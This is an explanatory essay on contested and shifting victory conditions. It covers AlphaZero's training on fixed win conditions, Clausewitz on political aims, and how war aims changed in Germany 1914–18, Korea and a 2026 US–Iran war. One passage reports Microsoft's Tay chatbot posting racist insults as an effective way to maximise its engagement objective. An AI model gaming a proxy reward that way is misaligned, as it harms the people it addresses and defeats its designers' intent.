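# Contested and shifting victory conditions in war and politics

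## What a victory condition is, in games and in war

A victory condition is the standard that decides who has won a contest. In chess, Go and most other games, it is a win condition, a rule fixed before play that sorts the game's final states into wins, losses and draws. Wars and most of politics have no such rule. Governments choose their own aims, argue about them at home, bargain over them with allies and enemies, and revise them during the fighting. Historians may still disagree decades later about who won.

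Strategists have long worried about this. Computer scientists came to it more recently, after programs became the strongest players of chess and Go by learning from almost nothing but the win condition. The programs' success raised the question of whether a machine could learn strategy the same way where nobody has fixed what winning means.

### From checkmate to a number

Under *Article 1* of the laws of chess published by FIDE, the international chess federation, each player tries to attack the opponent's king so that the opponent has no legal move. A player who does this wins, and the game is a draw if neither player can possibly do it. In Go, two players place stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In either game, even people who disagree about much else can agree on the result by looking at the final position.

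A rule like that is easy to turn into a training signal. In reinforcement learning, an agent (here, a program that chooses actions) tries things out and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. The reward function is the rule that gives the agent a number for what happens. For example, a delivery robot might get 1 point for each parcel it delivers and lose 5 for each one it drops. The reward function for chess takes almost no design, since a win can be worth +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

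Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used those three numbers to train AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind. It started from the rules and random moves, and it learned by self-play, which means training an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. For each position a neural network produced a set of probabilities **p** over the possible moves and a number *v* between −1 and +1, its forecast of the result. Before each move the program ran 800 simulated continuations guided by these estimates, and this search returned an improved set of move probabilities, π. At the end of the game the program scored the last position under the rules, which gave the outcome *z*: +1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusted the network's parameters θ to reduce the quantity

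$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term shrinks as the forecasts get closer to the actual results, and the second shrinks as the network's initial move estimates get closer to the search's output. The third only keeps the parameters from growing large. The adjusted network then played the next games. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, and 24 million of shogi (Japanese chess) and 21 million of Go in somewhat longer runs. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after about four hours of training, and the finished version lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish.

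The program was not told that a queen is worth more than a knight. It learned to judge positions entirely from the scores of finished games, real or simulated. The forecast *v* approximates the average outcome from a position, which is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. That average is meaningful only because +1 stood for the same thing in all 44 million games.

The win condition is a convention, and people have changed it. In shatranj, an ancestor of modern chess, stalemate (the player to move has no legal move, but the king is not under attack) counted as a win for the other side; today it is a draw. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, brought the old rule back as one of nine variants of chess, which turned some drawn endgame positions into wins. They trained a new AlphaZero from scratch for each variant, so the rule stayed fixed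 within each training run.

AI's success at board games probably doesn't depend on both players seeing the whole board. In Generals.io, an online war game, two players move at the same time and hunt for each other's general while seeing only part of the map. The hidden information makes the game harder, but the rules still settle who has won. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) describes the rewards in such games as "usually just 1 (win) and -1 (lose)", which gives an agent little guidance over hundreds of moves. Its agent therefore also received small rewards during play, equal to γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a rough score for a position, s and s′ are the positions before and after a move, and γ is a discount on later rewards. These additions speed up learning, and because they largely cancel out over a whole game, they don't change which strategy is best. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io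 Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a later agent that reached superhuman play by training on the expected final outcome.

Even with a perfect win condition, a program may not learn to play perfectly. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) reports an experiment by Bei Zhou and Søren Riis on Nim, a children's matchstick game in which mathematicians can calculate the best move for every position. Agents trained in AlphaZero's style kept missing best moves even after heavy training, and their predictions became close to random as the board grew. So if a learning program does badly at strategy in war, the missing win condition is only one possible cause.

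### Terms for contests and for wars

Chess is a zero-sum contest because one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In a general-sum contest, both sides can gain or both can lose. If two states wreck a port while fighting over it, for example, both end up poorer. Nearly every real war involves some mutual loss of this kind.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If everyone in a country drives on the right, no single driver gains by moving to the left. Everyone driving on the left would also be an equilibrium, and a driver cannot work out which of the two to expect just from wanting to arrive safely. Two-player zero-sum games can also have several equilibria, but all of them give a player the same expected result, so a best strategy is one that guarantees at least that result against any opponent.

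Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general and theorist, used the term "political object" for the political purpose for which a state fights. The military aim is what the armed forces try to achieve to serve that purpose. Suppose a government goes to war so that its merchant ships can use a strait again. Free passage is the political object, and destroying the guns on the shore is the military aim. The navy could destroy every gun, but shipowners might still stay away because no insurer will cover the voyage. In *On War*, Clausewitz wrote that what a war effort should aim at is "just as variable" as the political object and the circumstances of the war.

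Nobody can observe "free passage" directly, so the government in this example might count ships per week instead. Such a substitute is called a proxy measure. Proxies are risky to use as rewards. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) describes Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose objective was to engage people on Twitter. Within a day it was posting racist insults, which, according to the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, was an effective way to maximise engagement.

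Military simulations also depend on proxies. *AGAMOTTO* (2026), a framework for evaluating tactical plans with AI, treats the rewards of a simulated battle as "defined arbitrarily", though probably tied to terrain held, enemies destroyed and friendly troops lost. Designers of commercial wargames use victory points in much the same way, and players have learned to exploit them. Players often gamble everything on the last turn because the scoring doesn't count what the enemy could do next, which a general in a real war would have to face.

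### How a victory condition can fail to be fixed

The claim that "war has no win condition" conflates several problems, which some notation helps to separate. Let *R*(*s*) be the value someone assigns to a final state *s*. In chess, *R* is a single function that anyone can look up.

A victory condition may be vague. Suppose a cabinet orders its army to "restore stability" in a border province, and a year later attacks have fallen from forty a month to twelve. No one can tell whether this is success, even with better intelligence, because the cabinet never decided what value *R* takes for a province with twelve attacks a month.

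People may also dispute the victory condition. Suppose two allies fight the same enemy, one to recover its own mines and the other to remove the enemy's ruler from office. A ceasefire returns the mines but leaves the ruler in place. The first ally calls this a victory and the second calls it a defeat, though neither has misunderstood the outcome. Their victory conditions are two exact functions, *R*₁ and *R*₂, that rate the same outcome differently. The same split can occur within a single government. In practice, vague wording often hides a dispute, since allies who would disagree about mines and rulers can both sign a statement about "lasting security".

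A victory condition can also change over time, even if it is clear and undisputed on any given day. For example, a government might send its navy to recover an island, then lose an election over taxes eight months later to a successor that wants only to bring the captured sailors home. An admiral who spent the summer preparing a landing has then prepared for something the new government doesn't want. The function in this case depends on time, so we write it as *R*ₜ.

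A victory condition is probably hardest to plan for when the contest changes it. For example, an army might cross a border to reopen a trade road. If the enemy responds by shelling the capital, voters who never cared about the road might within a week demand the destruction of every gun in range. The value of a final state *s* then also depends on the history of moves *h* that led to it, and can be written *R*(*s*, *h*). A commander cannot judge a strategy only by how well it reaches the goal, because the strategy helps determine what the goal will be.

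An opponent in war, unlike a losing chess player, can bring about such a change on purpose. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) expect that if machines become good at solving a given military problem, a clever adversary will try to change the problem. They suggest that it might attack the cohesion of an alliance or a society, or stir up moral controversy, and that wars could become longer and less decisive as a result.

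### The objection

Mind Matters' *Why AI Can’t Win Wars As If Wars Were Chess Games* argues against machine strategists by comparing war with board games. Board games have clearly defined states, so a well-designed search can find the advantageous ones. Some narrow tactical problems are similar, such as choosing a search pattern for an enemy submarine. At the higher levels of war, the essay argues, the states are ambiguous and practically infinite in number, and the problems need solutions that optimising an objective function cannot reach. It adds that often, even afterwards, "neither side truly understands what they were trying to achieve".

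The part about numbers is weak. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, far too many for any program to go through, and programs mastered it anyway by learning which few moves deserved attention. The part about purpose is harder to answer. Spelled out, it rests on three premises about what an agent needs in order to learn strategy through reward:

1. The objective is known and stays constant during training.
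2. People agree on a standard of success.
3. The objective picks out a best strategy.

War and politics, the objection runs, supply none of these.

People who build AI systems accept something close to the requirement of a known objective. In the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis says a problem is suitable for AI when it has an enormous space of combinations, enough data or a simulator, and a clear objective to minimise or maximise, which in games means winning or the score. A vague aim does not meet the last condition, and an aim that shifts through an election or the fighting may meet it when training starts but not later.

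Agreement can be difficult even when allies want the same things. In *Fighting with Data*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) points out that people may still dispute the merit of a machine-generated plan after they know how it turned out. A plan that failed may have been the best one available, and one that worked may have rested on a spurious correlation. A reward based on results would therefore penalize some good plans and reinforce some lucky ones. In chess, too, a sound move can precede a loss, but AlphaZero could average over millions of games, whereas no one can refight a war.

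The premise that there is a best strategy is somewhat separate from the others, because it could be false even in a war with a clear, agreed and unchanging objective. Two countries that share a river may both want peace and water above all. Several ways of dividing the water might each be stable once both countries had settled on it, and their wish for peace does not determine which one they settle on. Each country's best strategy depends on which division the other expects.

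Goldfarb and Lindsay are less sceptical than Mind Matters. They divide a decision into prediction (filling in missing information) and judgment (specifying what the outcomes are worth). They expect machines to do well where data are plentiful and goals well defined, as in logistics, and people to keep the advantage in strategy and command. They see setting an operation's objectives and limits as a matter of political preference and moral value, where AI is of little help. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), they add that war may lack both the good data and the clear judgment that machine prediction depends on. Their argument is mainly about who has to supply the objective. It does not rule out a machine that learns to pursue an objective well once people have supplied one, and adapts when they revise it.

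Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, make a related objection that is easy to confuse with this one. They argue that command requires abductive reasoning, which means inferring a plausible explanation from incomplete signs, whereas machine learning works by induction from past cases, and that no amount of data or computing power can turn induction into abduction. If they are right, a machine could not command even in a war with a win condition as clear as checkmate, so their argument is independent of the three premises.

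Someone who accepts the premises and says that learning strategy "needs" a fixed objective may mean that no method could ever learn it without one, or only that present methods cannot. Hassabis limited his own list to the techniques available today. An agent that copes with a changing objective, learns from people who disagree, or plays well in a game with several equilibria would be a counterexample to the stronger claim. The weaker claim could still be true if the agent's method worked only in small games with a tidy simulator.

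## Clausewitz on the political purpose of war

Clausewitz worked on *On War* from about 1816 to 1830 and died before finishing it. His widow, Marie von Brühl, published it in 1832. *Military Strategy and the Political Dynamics of War* (Roger Clark, 2025) traces the idea that war is political back to Cicero. Clausewitz went further and tried to work out how a political purpose limits a war, and why that purpose may change during the fighting.

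Clausewitz makes most of the argument in the first two chapters of Book I and in Book VIII, on war plans, which is in *On War, vol. 3*. The two books are not always consistent with each other.

### From disarming the enemy to making peace

Book I begins with war in the abstract. Clausewitz compares it to a large-scale duel in which each side uses force to make the other do its will. An enemy who can still fight can still refuse, so the only sure way to impose one's will is to disarm them. Each side must also fear being disarmed first, so each tries to outdo the other's efforts, and the concept of war alone sets no limit on this escalation. In this imaginary war, the military aim displaces the political object, and two states would fight as hard over a fishing port as over a throne.

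Clausewitz argues that real wars are different for three reasons. The two states already know something about each other and can guess what the other will do. They cannot use all their strength at once, because fortresses, population and allies take time to come into play. And the result of a war is not always final, since a defeated state may see its defeat as a passing misfortune that later politics can repair. A government therefore has reasons to do less than its utmost, and it can use its political object to decide how much to do. The less it demands, the less its enemy will do to resist, and the more easily the government will drop the demand if things go badly.

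People limit their effort in a war according to how much they value its political object, not according to the object's size on a map. Clausewitz points out that the same object can rouse one people and leave another indifferent, and that a trivial quarrel between two very hostile states can set off an explosion of violence.

In Chapter 2, Clausewitz turns this into a rule for ending wars. When the effort exceeds the value of the political object, he writes, the state must give up the object and make peace. He seems to count past effort as well as future effort, because he says that both weigh on the decision. Suppose a king values a border district at 10, has already spent 7 on the war, and expects to need 6 more. The total is 13, so by Clausewitz's rule he should stop. An economist would tell him to ignore the 7, which he can't get back, and to carry on, since he can still get something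 worth 10 for 6. Tired governments may well count past effort, but a rule that counts it would end some wars that the king still had reason to fight.

Peace can therefore come while both armies are still in the field. A state may give in because it thinks victory is unlikely or not worth the sacrifice, and its enemy can strengthen either belief, for example by defeating its army or breaking up its alliance. The side that wants peace less gets the better terms. Much later, bargaining theorists built formal models on a similar comparison.

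In a note of 1827, which Saunders (2020) quotes in *Logic and Grammar*, Clausewitz divided wars into two types. In one, a state sets out to overthrow its enemy, to leave it politically helpless or militarily impotent. In the other, it wants only some frontier districts, to keep or to trade at the peace talks. In Book VIII, he adds that overthrowing an enemy need not mean conquering the whole country. He thought that reaching Paris in 1792 would probably have ended the war for the Germans for a time, but that taking the city in 1814 would not have been enough if Napoleon had still commanded a considerable army. The attacker has to find whatever the enemy's power depends on, which Clausewitz calls its centre of gravity. A state too weak or too cautious to try to overthrow its enemy can aim to take part of the enemy's territory, or to defend its own and wait for better times.

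### How the aim changes

In Michael Howard and Peter Paret's translation, Clausewitz writes that the political aim is not "a tyrant" and must adapt to the means the state has chosen. This can change the aim radically, though it remains the first consideration. He goes further in Chapter 2 of Book I, writing that the original political objects "can greatly alter during the course of the war" and may end up entirely different, because events and their probable consequences influence them.

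Book VIII has examples of aims that grow and aims that fade. Clausewitz suspects that Tsar Alexander I did not think of ruining Napoleon completely when he went to war in 1812, although that eventually happened. An aim may fade when a government that expected to be slightly stronger discovers that it is weaker. Often it then has neither the money nor the will for a bigger effort, so it does what it can and hopes for something better, and the war drags on. Clausewitz also says that a state with an ambitious aim very often changes its mind when the time comes to act, and that this helps give wars their indefinite character.

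Clausewitz does not distinguish between giving up an aim because the war has become too hard and changing what one wants, though the two look alike from outside. A king who gives up a district because it has come to demand too much sacrifice may value it as much as before, and someone who knew from the start how much he valued it could have predicted when he would stop. The remark about adapting to the means fits this king. The sentence about objects altering is broad enough to also cover wars that change what people want, like the imagined war over a trade road once the enemy had shelled the capital.

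### Polarity

Clausewitz was puzzled that armies at war spend so much time doing nothing. If waiting helps one commander, it should hurt the other, who ought then to act. His explanation depends on a principle he calls polarity, which holds when two sides have opposite interests in the same thing, so that one side's gain exactly cancels the other's loss. His example is a battle, which both sides want to win but only one can.

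Two opposing generals may both do best to wait, even though they have directly opposed interests in when one of them attacks. Suppose general A would rather attack in four weeks than today. General B would then rather be attacked today than in four weeks. This does not mean B should attack today, because attacking differs from defending and is, in Clausewitz's view, the weaker form of fighting.

Clausewitz used polarity, the idea that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, to explain pauses in campaigns. He did not build a theory of national interests on it, and a passage in Book VIII suggests that he didn't think it held for the interests behind a war. He argues that a state that loses a province and takes one of equal value from its enemy has lost more than it has gained, because it has to tie up troops to hold its conquest and the suffering of its own people matters more to it than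 the new land does. The same reasoning applies to its enemy, so both would be better off if they swapped the provinces back. In modern terms such a war is general-sum, even if every battle in it had one winner. A battle itself is zero-sum only if victory is all that counts, since both armies lose men.

### Outlasting a stronger enemy

A state that cannot overthrow its enemy can still try to wear it out. In Book I, Clausewitz advises such a state to aim for as little as possible, which means simply resisting. If resistance gives it enough of an advantage to offset the enemy's greater strength, the enemy will eventually need to put in more effort than its goal is worth. His example is Frederick the Great of Prussia in the Seven Years' War (1756–63). Frederick could never have overthrown Austria, but he used his army sparingly until the allies against him saw how much more effort they would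 need and made peace.

In Book VIII, Clausewitz is much more doubtful that a defender can win by exhausting the attacker. The defender is usually the weaker side, so equal losses hurt it more, and it has often lost territory and resources as well. The attacker may not tire first. Clausewitz admits that the exhaustion of the stronger side has brought about peace in many cases, but he attributes this to the indecision that is so common in war, and he thinks no theory of defence can rely on it. He argues that a defender too weak to strike back should instead play for time, in the hope that it gains a new ally or the enemy's alliance breaks up. Frederick's war supports this account too, since Russia made peace with him in 1762 after the Empress Elizabeth died and an admirer of his took the throne.

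The disagreement is partly about what to measure. In Book VIII Clausewitz compares the two sides' forces, and the smaller force usually runs out first. In Book I he compares each side's sacrifices with how much it values its political object, and a strong state fighting over something it hardly cares about may reach its limit while most of its army is intact. So outlasting the enemy is a reasonable plan against a state with little at stake, but probably a bad one against a state that believes its survival is at risk.

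Smith (2020), in *Clausewitz's Definition of War and its Limits*, thinks that when Clausewitz remarked that results are not always final, he had in mind Jena, where Napoleon crushed the Prussian army in 1806. Prussia then lost half its population, yet by Clausewitz's account it went back to war with an army twice as strong as in 1806, and in 1814 the allies took Paris. Anyone judging the war of 1806 two years later would have called it a decisive French victory, and *On War* gives no rule for how long to wait before treating a result as final.

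### Knowing the aim before the first shot

At the start of Chapter 2 of Book VIII, Clausewitz writes that "no War is commenced, or, at least, no War should be commenced," unless people first ask what they want to attain by the war and what they want to attain in it. The first is the political object, and the second is the military aim. The answers, he says, determine the course of the war and the effort that goes into it.

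This is hard to reconcile with Book I, where the objects of a war can change entirely, so a clear answer at the start may be useless later. Part of the difficulty is that Clausewitz had rewritten only the first chapters of Book I when he died. But his planned revision did not reject his earlier theories, and the remark about states that change their minds at the last moment comes from Book VIII itself.

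Being clear about an aim does not require keeping it forever. A cabinet can know exactly what it wants in March and want something else in June, but it can tell whether it has changed its mind only if it knew what it wanted in the first place.

How far ahead a government has to think also depends on the war. Frederick invaded Austrian territory several times merely to gain time and strength, and could do so without risking his whole existence. When Austria and Prussia fought Napoleon in 1805 and 1806, they wanted only to drive the French back over the Rhine, but Napoleon was capable of destroying them. Clausewitz thinks they should have worked through everything that might follow from their first step, up to the peace. He admits they could hardly have known this at the time.

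A government also has to decide what a partial success is worth, and Book VIII describes two extreme ways to judge this. At one extreme, only the final result counts, as in chess. On this view, taking Moscow in 1812 was worth nothing to Napoleon because it did not bring him peace. At the other extreme, each success has its own value, and a state collects them like counters in a game. Clausewitz says that no real war fits either picture completely. A government that is clear about its final object therefore still has to judge such things as how much a captured fortress is worth if the enemy fights on.

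### Description or advice

Clausewitz's best-known statement, that war is a continuation of policy by other means, can be read as a description of all wars or as a recommendation for how to run them. Smith reads it as a recommendation that governments treat war as an instrument of policy, and says they find this difficult. The article *Clausewitz and the politics of war* agrees with the historian Hew Strachan that Clausewitz meant to describe war, and that later strategists turned his description into a doctrine for matching force to objectives.

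Book VIII supports both readings. Clausewitz is describing war when he says that most wars are half-hearted and inconsistent because of the mass of interests and circumstances within a state. He also plainly gives advice, saying that it is absurd to ask a general for a purely military plan and that the commander-in-chief should sit in the cabinet. Governments could have ignored this advice. Saunders reports that Helmuth von Moltke, who later led the Prussian general staff, held that policy must never interfere in how the army pursues its military object. Moltke's recommendation would have been pointless if political control came automatically with every war.

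Clausewitz's claim is hard to test as a description of war. When policy seems to have damaged a war effort, he blames the mistaken policy and not the influence of policy on war. A muddled war then becomes evidence of muddled policy, and it's difficult to imagine a war that would count against him. The claim has more content as advice, because a government can fail to follow it. Saunders, drawing on Strachan, mentions the lack of clear political objectives in the campaigns in Afghanistan and Iraq after 2001. Even if the governments that fought them ignored good advice, those wars still fit the description, because they can be read as expressing those states' politics.

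### Policy or politics

The German word *Politik* can mean "policy", a government's course of action, or "politics", the whole system and struggle from which policies emerge. English readers of Clausewitz mostly use Howard and Paret's 1976 translation, although specialists regard Otto Jolles's 1943 version as more accurate. Howard and Paret tended to choose "policy", and The American Interest's *A Clausewitz for Every Season* (2007) treats that choice as a matter of substance. "Policy" suggests a state with one purpose, even if that purpose is hard to identify, whereas "politics" allows for ministers, parties and generals who want different things from the same war, including things that have little to do with the enemy.

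*Clausewitz and the politics of war* argues for the broader meaning. In an early manuscript, Clausewitz called war a continuation of the natural interest of states. He later wrote *Staatspolitik* (state policy) instead, and after 1827 simply *Politik*. According to the article, he needed the wider term because state interest could not explain the limited wars of the eighteenth century, which owed much to rulers' ambition and vanity. Book VIII offers some direct support for this. Clausewitz says there that even if the mind that decides on a war never loses sight of its aim, the other minds in the state may, which leads to opposition and inertia.

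The main evidence for the narrower meaning comes from the same book, where Clausewitz assumes that policy reconciles all the interests within a state and represents them to other states. He concedes that policy may instead serve the private interests and vanity of rulers, but says this does not concern him here. The article treats the passage as a view about how rulers should behave, not a denial that they behave otherwise. That seems right, given his concession. But the passage also shows that Clausewitz chose to reason about war as if each state had a single set of interests. The article's own definition of strategy, as a balance between policy objectives and a favourable share of political power, goes well beyond anything in *On War*.

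The interests of France alone do not explain the risks Napoleon took in 1812 and 1815. Saunders quotes the historian Sibylle Scheipers, who argues that Napoleon had to keep advancing in 1812 to secure his political support in Paris, and that Alexander could deny him success by refusing to make peace. In 1815 Napoleon again needed a victory in battle to save his position at home, and he risked everything at Waterloo.

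## How and why war aims change during a war

Several pressures can change a government's aims during a war, including a leader's need to protect his position at home, which Napoleon faced in Paris. Germany faced most of these pressures between 1914 and 1918. According to 1914-1918-online's *War Aims and War Aims Discussions (Germany)* (2017), German leaders entered the war without coherent aims and worked out their long-term objectives during the fighting.

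### What raises and lowers aims

Success enlarges war aims. Germany's early victories in August 1914 prompted many plans for annexation, and on 9 September, when France seemed close to collapse, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg drew up a programme that would have made Belgium a vassal state and France economically dependent. Germany's aims also grew with success in the east. *How the War in Ukraine Might End* (Gessen, 2022) recounts that the Bolsheviks refused to go on fighting after they took power in Russia, and walked out of the peace talks at Brest-Litovsk. The German army kept advancing until the Bolsheviks accepted harsher terms than Germany had proposed three weeks earlier. By 1918 German strategists were imagining a German-ruled area from the Bay of Biscay to the Urals.

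Leaders reduce their aims when they expect to lose more by fighting on, as Clausewitz's king did with his border district. The German politician Matthias Erzberger demanded large annexations in 1914 but later helped bring together the parties behind the German parliament's peace resolution of July 1917, which rejected taking territory by force.

Losses that a country has already suffered can instead raise its aims. *The Lost History of 1914* (2012) quotes Bethmann Hollweg telling the Kaiser that Germany needed a peace that its people would feel "to recompense it in full for the enormous sacrifices". Clausewitz, by contrast, counted past effort as a reason to stop. We therefore can't tell from the number of casualties whether a government will lower its aims for fear of more deaths or raise them out of a sense of obligation to the dead.

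Aims also change when power shifts among people who want different things. Historians now often see the September programme as a loose collection of demands from various German groups. After the generals Hindenburg and Ludendorff took command of the army in August 1916, the groups that wanted annexations gained influence, and German aims grew while the chances of victory fell. Allied states can also pursue different aims in the same war, as South Korea and the United States did in the Korean War.

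Finally, an enemy can create a new war aim by taking away something a government already values. Britain fought from 1914 to restore Belgium's independence. It had wanted Belgium to be independent in July 1914 too, but there was nothing to restore until Germany invaded, so Britain's aims could change even if its values did not.

### Goemans on leaders who cannot afford to lose

Leaders have their own fates to consider as well as their country's. In *War and Punishment*, Goemans (2000) argues that two sides fight until they know enough about each other to agree on how the war would probably end, but that some leaders then continue a losing war anyway. He sorts governments into democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes. In mixed regimes, several groups compete for power but much of the population is excluded.

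The crucial difference lies in what happens to the leader after a defeat. Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, finds that only the leaders of mixed regimes are likely to lose power and also suffer exile, prison or death whether they lose moderately or disastrously. Suppose a leader expects to suffer a personal penalty *M* for settling now on moderately bad terms and *D* for a disastrous defeat. Fighting on brings victory, and no penalty, with probability *p*, and disaster otherwise. The leader then prefers to fight on if

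$$(1-p)D < M$$

If *M* is 2 and *D* is 10, the chance of victory has to be above 80%. If both are 10, any chance is enough. Goemans calls this a "gamble for resurrection". The calculation leaves out how many soldiers will die, because *M* and *D* are the leader's own penalties. The calculation also suggests why a losing leader's demands might grow, because a peace that falls short of victory is no safer for that leader than a rout.

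To test the theory, Goemans classified the leaders of every country at war between 1816 and 1995. He found that wars in which a mixed regime was losing lasted longer than others and killed more soldiers on both sides. His main case is Germany. By Goemans's account, which Gessen reports, the Kaiser and his war cabinet concluded on 17 November 1914 that they could not win, but they fought on for four years because they expected defeat to bring revolution. In 1917 they began unrestricted submarine warfare, which might have starved Britain into making peace but instead brought the United States into the war.

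Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg faced real domestic pressure. General Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of staff, wanted to tell the public how bad the military situation was after the Battle of the Marne in September 1914, but Bethmann Hollweg refused. He was already privately pursuing smaller aims, while radical nationalists attacked him in public as a slacker.

Revolution overthrew the Kaiser in 1918, but only after a disastrous defeat. Goemans's argument holds only if a moderate defeat in 1914 would have been about as dangerous for the Kaiser, and the German case alone cannot show this. The comparison across many wars is better evidence. Germany's leaders were also not solely responsible for the war's length. In the autumn of 1917, its civilian leaders were willing to consider a peace in the west that restored Belgium, with Germany gaining at Russia's expense instead, but the French and British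 governments did not follow up the secret contacts.

Later research supports the idea that leaders' personal fates matter, though their effect does not always depend on regime type. In a University of Maryland dissertation on civil wars between 1980 and 2010, Prorok found that leaders who bore responsibility for a war were less likely to end it or make concessions, and more likely to be punished if it went badly. Some leaders may have a safer option than gambling. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) found that wars ending in defeat were shorter when the losing side replaced its foreign minister, perhaps because a new minister lets the leader shift the blame. They tested only whether the wars ended sooner, not whether the leaders escaped punishment.

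### Korea, 1950–53

North Korea invaded South Korea across the 38th parallel on 25 June 1950. Four days later, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson said the United States was fighting solely to restore South Korea to its position before the invasion and to re-establish peace.

The aim grew that autumn. On 11 September President Truman approved a policy that allowed operations in the north if neither the Soviet Union nor China intervened. On 15 September General Douglas MacArthur landed troops at Inchon, far behind the front, and the North Korean army soon collapsed. On 7 October the UN General Assembly called for a unified, independent and democratic Korea, and American troops crossed the 38th parallel at about the same time.

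Chinese troops began crossing into Korea in large numbers later in October, and in late November they drove the UN forces back. Seoul fell in January 1951, and the UN forces retook it in March. On 11 April, Truman dismissed MacArthur, who had publicly pressed for a wider war. In May the administration adopted a policy paper under which the United States would still pursue a unified Korea as an ultimate objective, but by political means, while the military would seek an armistice. Talks began on 10 July 1951, with the front not far from where the war had started.

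By the spring of 1952, the main remaining obstacle to an armistice in Korea was the return of prisoners, an issue nobody had gone to war over. Many Chinese and North Korean prisoners did not want to go home, and Truman refused to send them back by force. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, still wanted to unify the country and opposed any armistice. In June 1953 he released about 27,000 North Korean prisoners, which nearly wrecked the deal. The armistice came on 27 July 1953, without South Korea's signature.

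Overconfidence after the Inchon landing, the usual explanation for the advance north, only partly accounts for it. The United States had supported a unified Korea at the UN since 1947, and Truman's advisers had planned for an advance before Inchon. The landing mostly made unification seem attainable by force, until China intervened. The demand about the prisoners, unlike unification, arose from the war itself, because it concerned people captured in the fighting.

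### Iran, 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the opening strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Evans (2026), in *Tactical Success, Strategic Failure?*, counts three purposes in President Trump's statements that day: to eliminate imminent threats, to bring the Iranian people freedom and, in effect, to change the regime. On 2 March Trump listed four aims. The United States would destroy Iran's missiles and its capacity to make them, destroy its navy, make sure it never obtained a nuclear weapon, and stop it from arming and directing armed groups abroad. Hours earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had listed four aims that did not include stopping Iran's support for armed groups.

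On 6 March Trump demanded "UNCONDITIONAL SURRENDER". His press secretary said the same day that this meant when Trump determined that Iran was no longer a threat. On 7 March Trump said that Iran had already surrendered, because its president had apologised to neighbouring countries for missile strikes. Later that month, after Khamenei's son Mojtaba had taken his father's place, Trump said that regime change had happened too, because so many Iranian leaders were dead.

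After the war began, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which ships carry a fifth of the world's oil and gas. Scribner (2026), in *Trump's evolving endgame for the Iran war, in 6 quotes*, reports that by April Trump had made reopening it a condition for ending the war. On 7 April he declared that the United States had exceeded all its military objectives, and a two-week ceasefire followed. The White House now said that "from day one" the aims had been to destroy Iran's missiles and drones, its navy and its arms industry.

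In mid-June the two governments signed a one-page memorandum that called for an immediate end to hostilities, the reopening of the strait and 60 days of talks on a final nuclear deal. Trump said it achieved "everything we set out to accomplish". Geo News' *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (2026), a Reuters report from that week, compared his aims with the results:

| Stated aim | Position in mid-June 2026 |
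|---|---|
| Destroy Iran's missiles and missile production | A month into the war, a third of the arsenal destroyed and another third probably damaged, destroyed or buried. The US commander said production had gone back by years, but Iran fired on Kuwait, Bahrain and Israel in June. |
| Destroy its navy | 161 ships destroyed, according to the US commander. Iran still kept the strait closed with speedboats, mines, drones and missile boats. |
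| Ensure it never obtains a nuclear weapon | US intelligence thought Iran could build one in less than a year, the same estimate as before the war. |
| Stop it from arming groups abroad | The groups were much weaker, largely because of earlier Israeli attacks. Iran showed no willingness to stop supporting them. |
| Obtain unconditional surrender and an "acceptable" leader | Mojtaba Khamenei was supreme leader, and his government was negotiating. |

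The United States came closest to achieving the aims it could pursue by destroying things, and made much less progress on those that depended on what Iran's government chose to do afterwards.

The memorandum lasted about three weeks. Iran began attacking merchant ships in the strait, the United States struck back, and the exchanges grew into sustained combat, according to Just Security's *Clausewitz on Operation Epic Fury* (2026). Trump said on 8 July that the deal was over, and the United States blockaded Iran's ports. By late July the two sides were talking again, with Oman and Qatar mediating. *US and Iran seek Hormuz compromise as Trump keeps military option open* (Eichner and Ben Ari, 2026) reports that Iran insisted that ships use a route it controlled.

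On 19 August Trump announced what he called the most crushing economic operation ever taken against any country. In September negotiators in New York discussed reopening the strait in exchange for an end to the blockade, as The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026) reported. The talks had stalled by the end of November. On 4 December Iran's top security official said Iran's seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported the same day that the US military had turned back or redirected at least 163 vessels, and that Trump was arguing that he needed neither new military action nor a deal.

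### Strategic failure or one constant aim

Evans, writing in April, thinks the administration confused the means of the war with its purpose, and changed the purpose whenever the means gave inconvenient results. Just Security, drawing on later events, similarly calls the campaign a limited military success in the service of a strategic failure.

Changing aims do not by themselves prove failure. Truman changed his twice, and South Korea survived. Evans accepts that aims may change during a war, but objects that Trump's were inconsistent in the opening days, before the fighting could have taught him much. Just Security argues that this would do damage because different aims need different plans. Overthrowing a government requires forces on the ground and someone ready to govern, while removing a nuclear threat requires finding the enriched uranium. A campaign that does not settle on one aim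 may be badly equipped for both. This is a good argument that the shifting aims made success less likely, though Iran might have closed the strait and kept its uranium even if Trump had kept to one aim.

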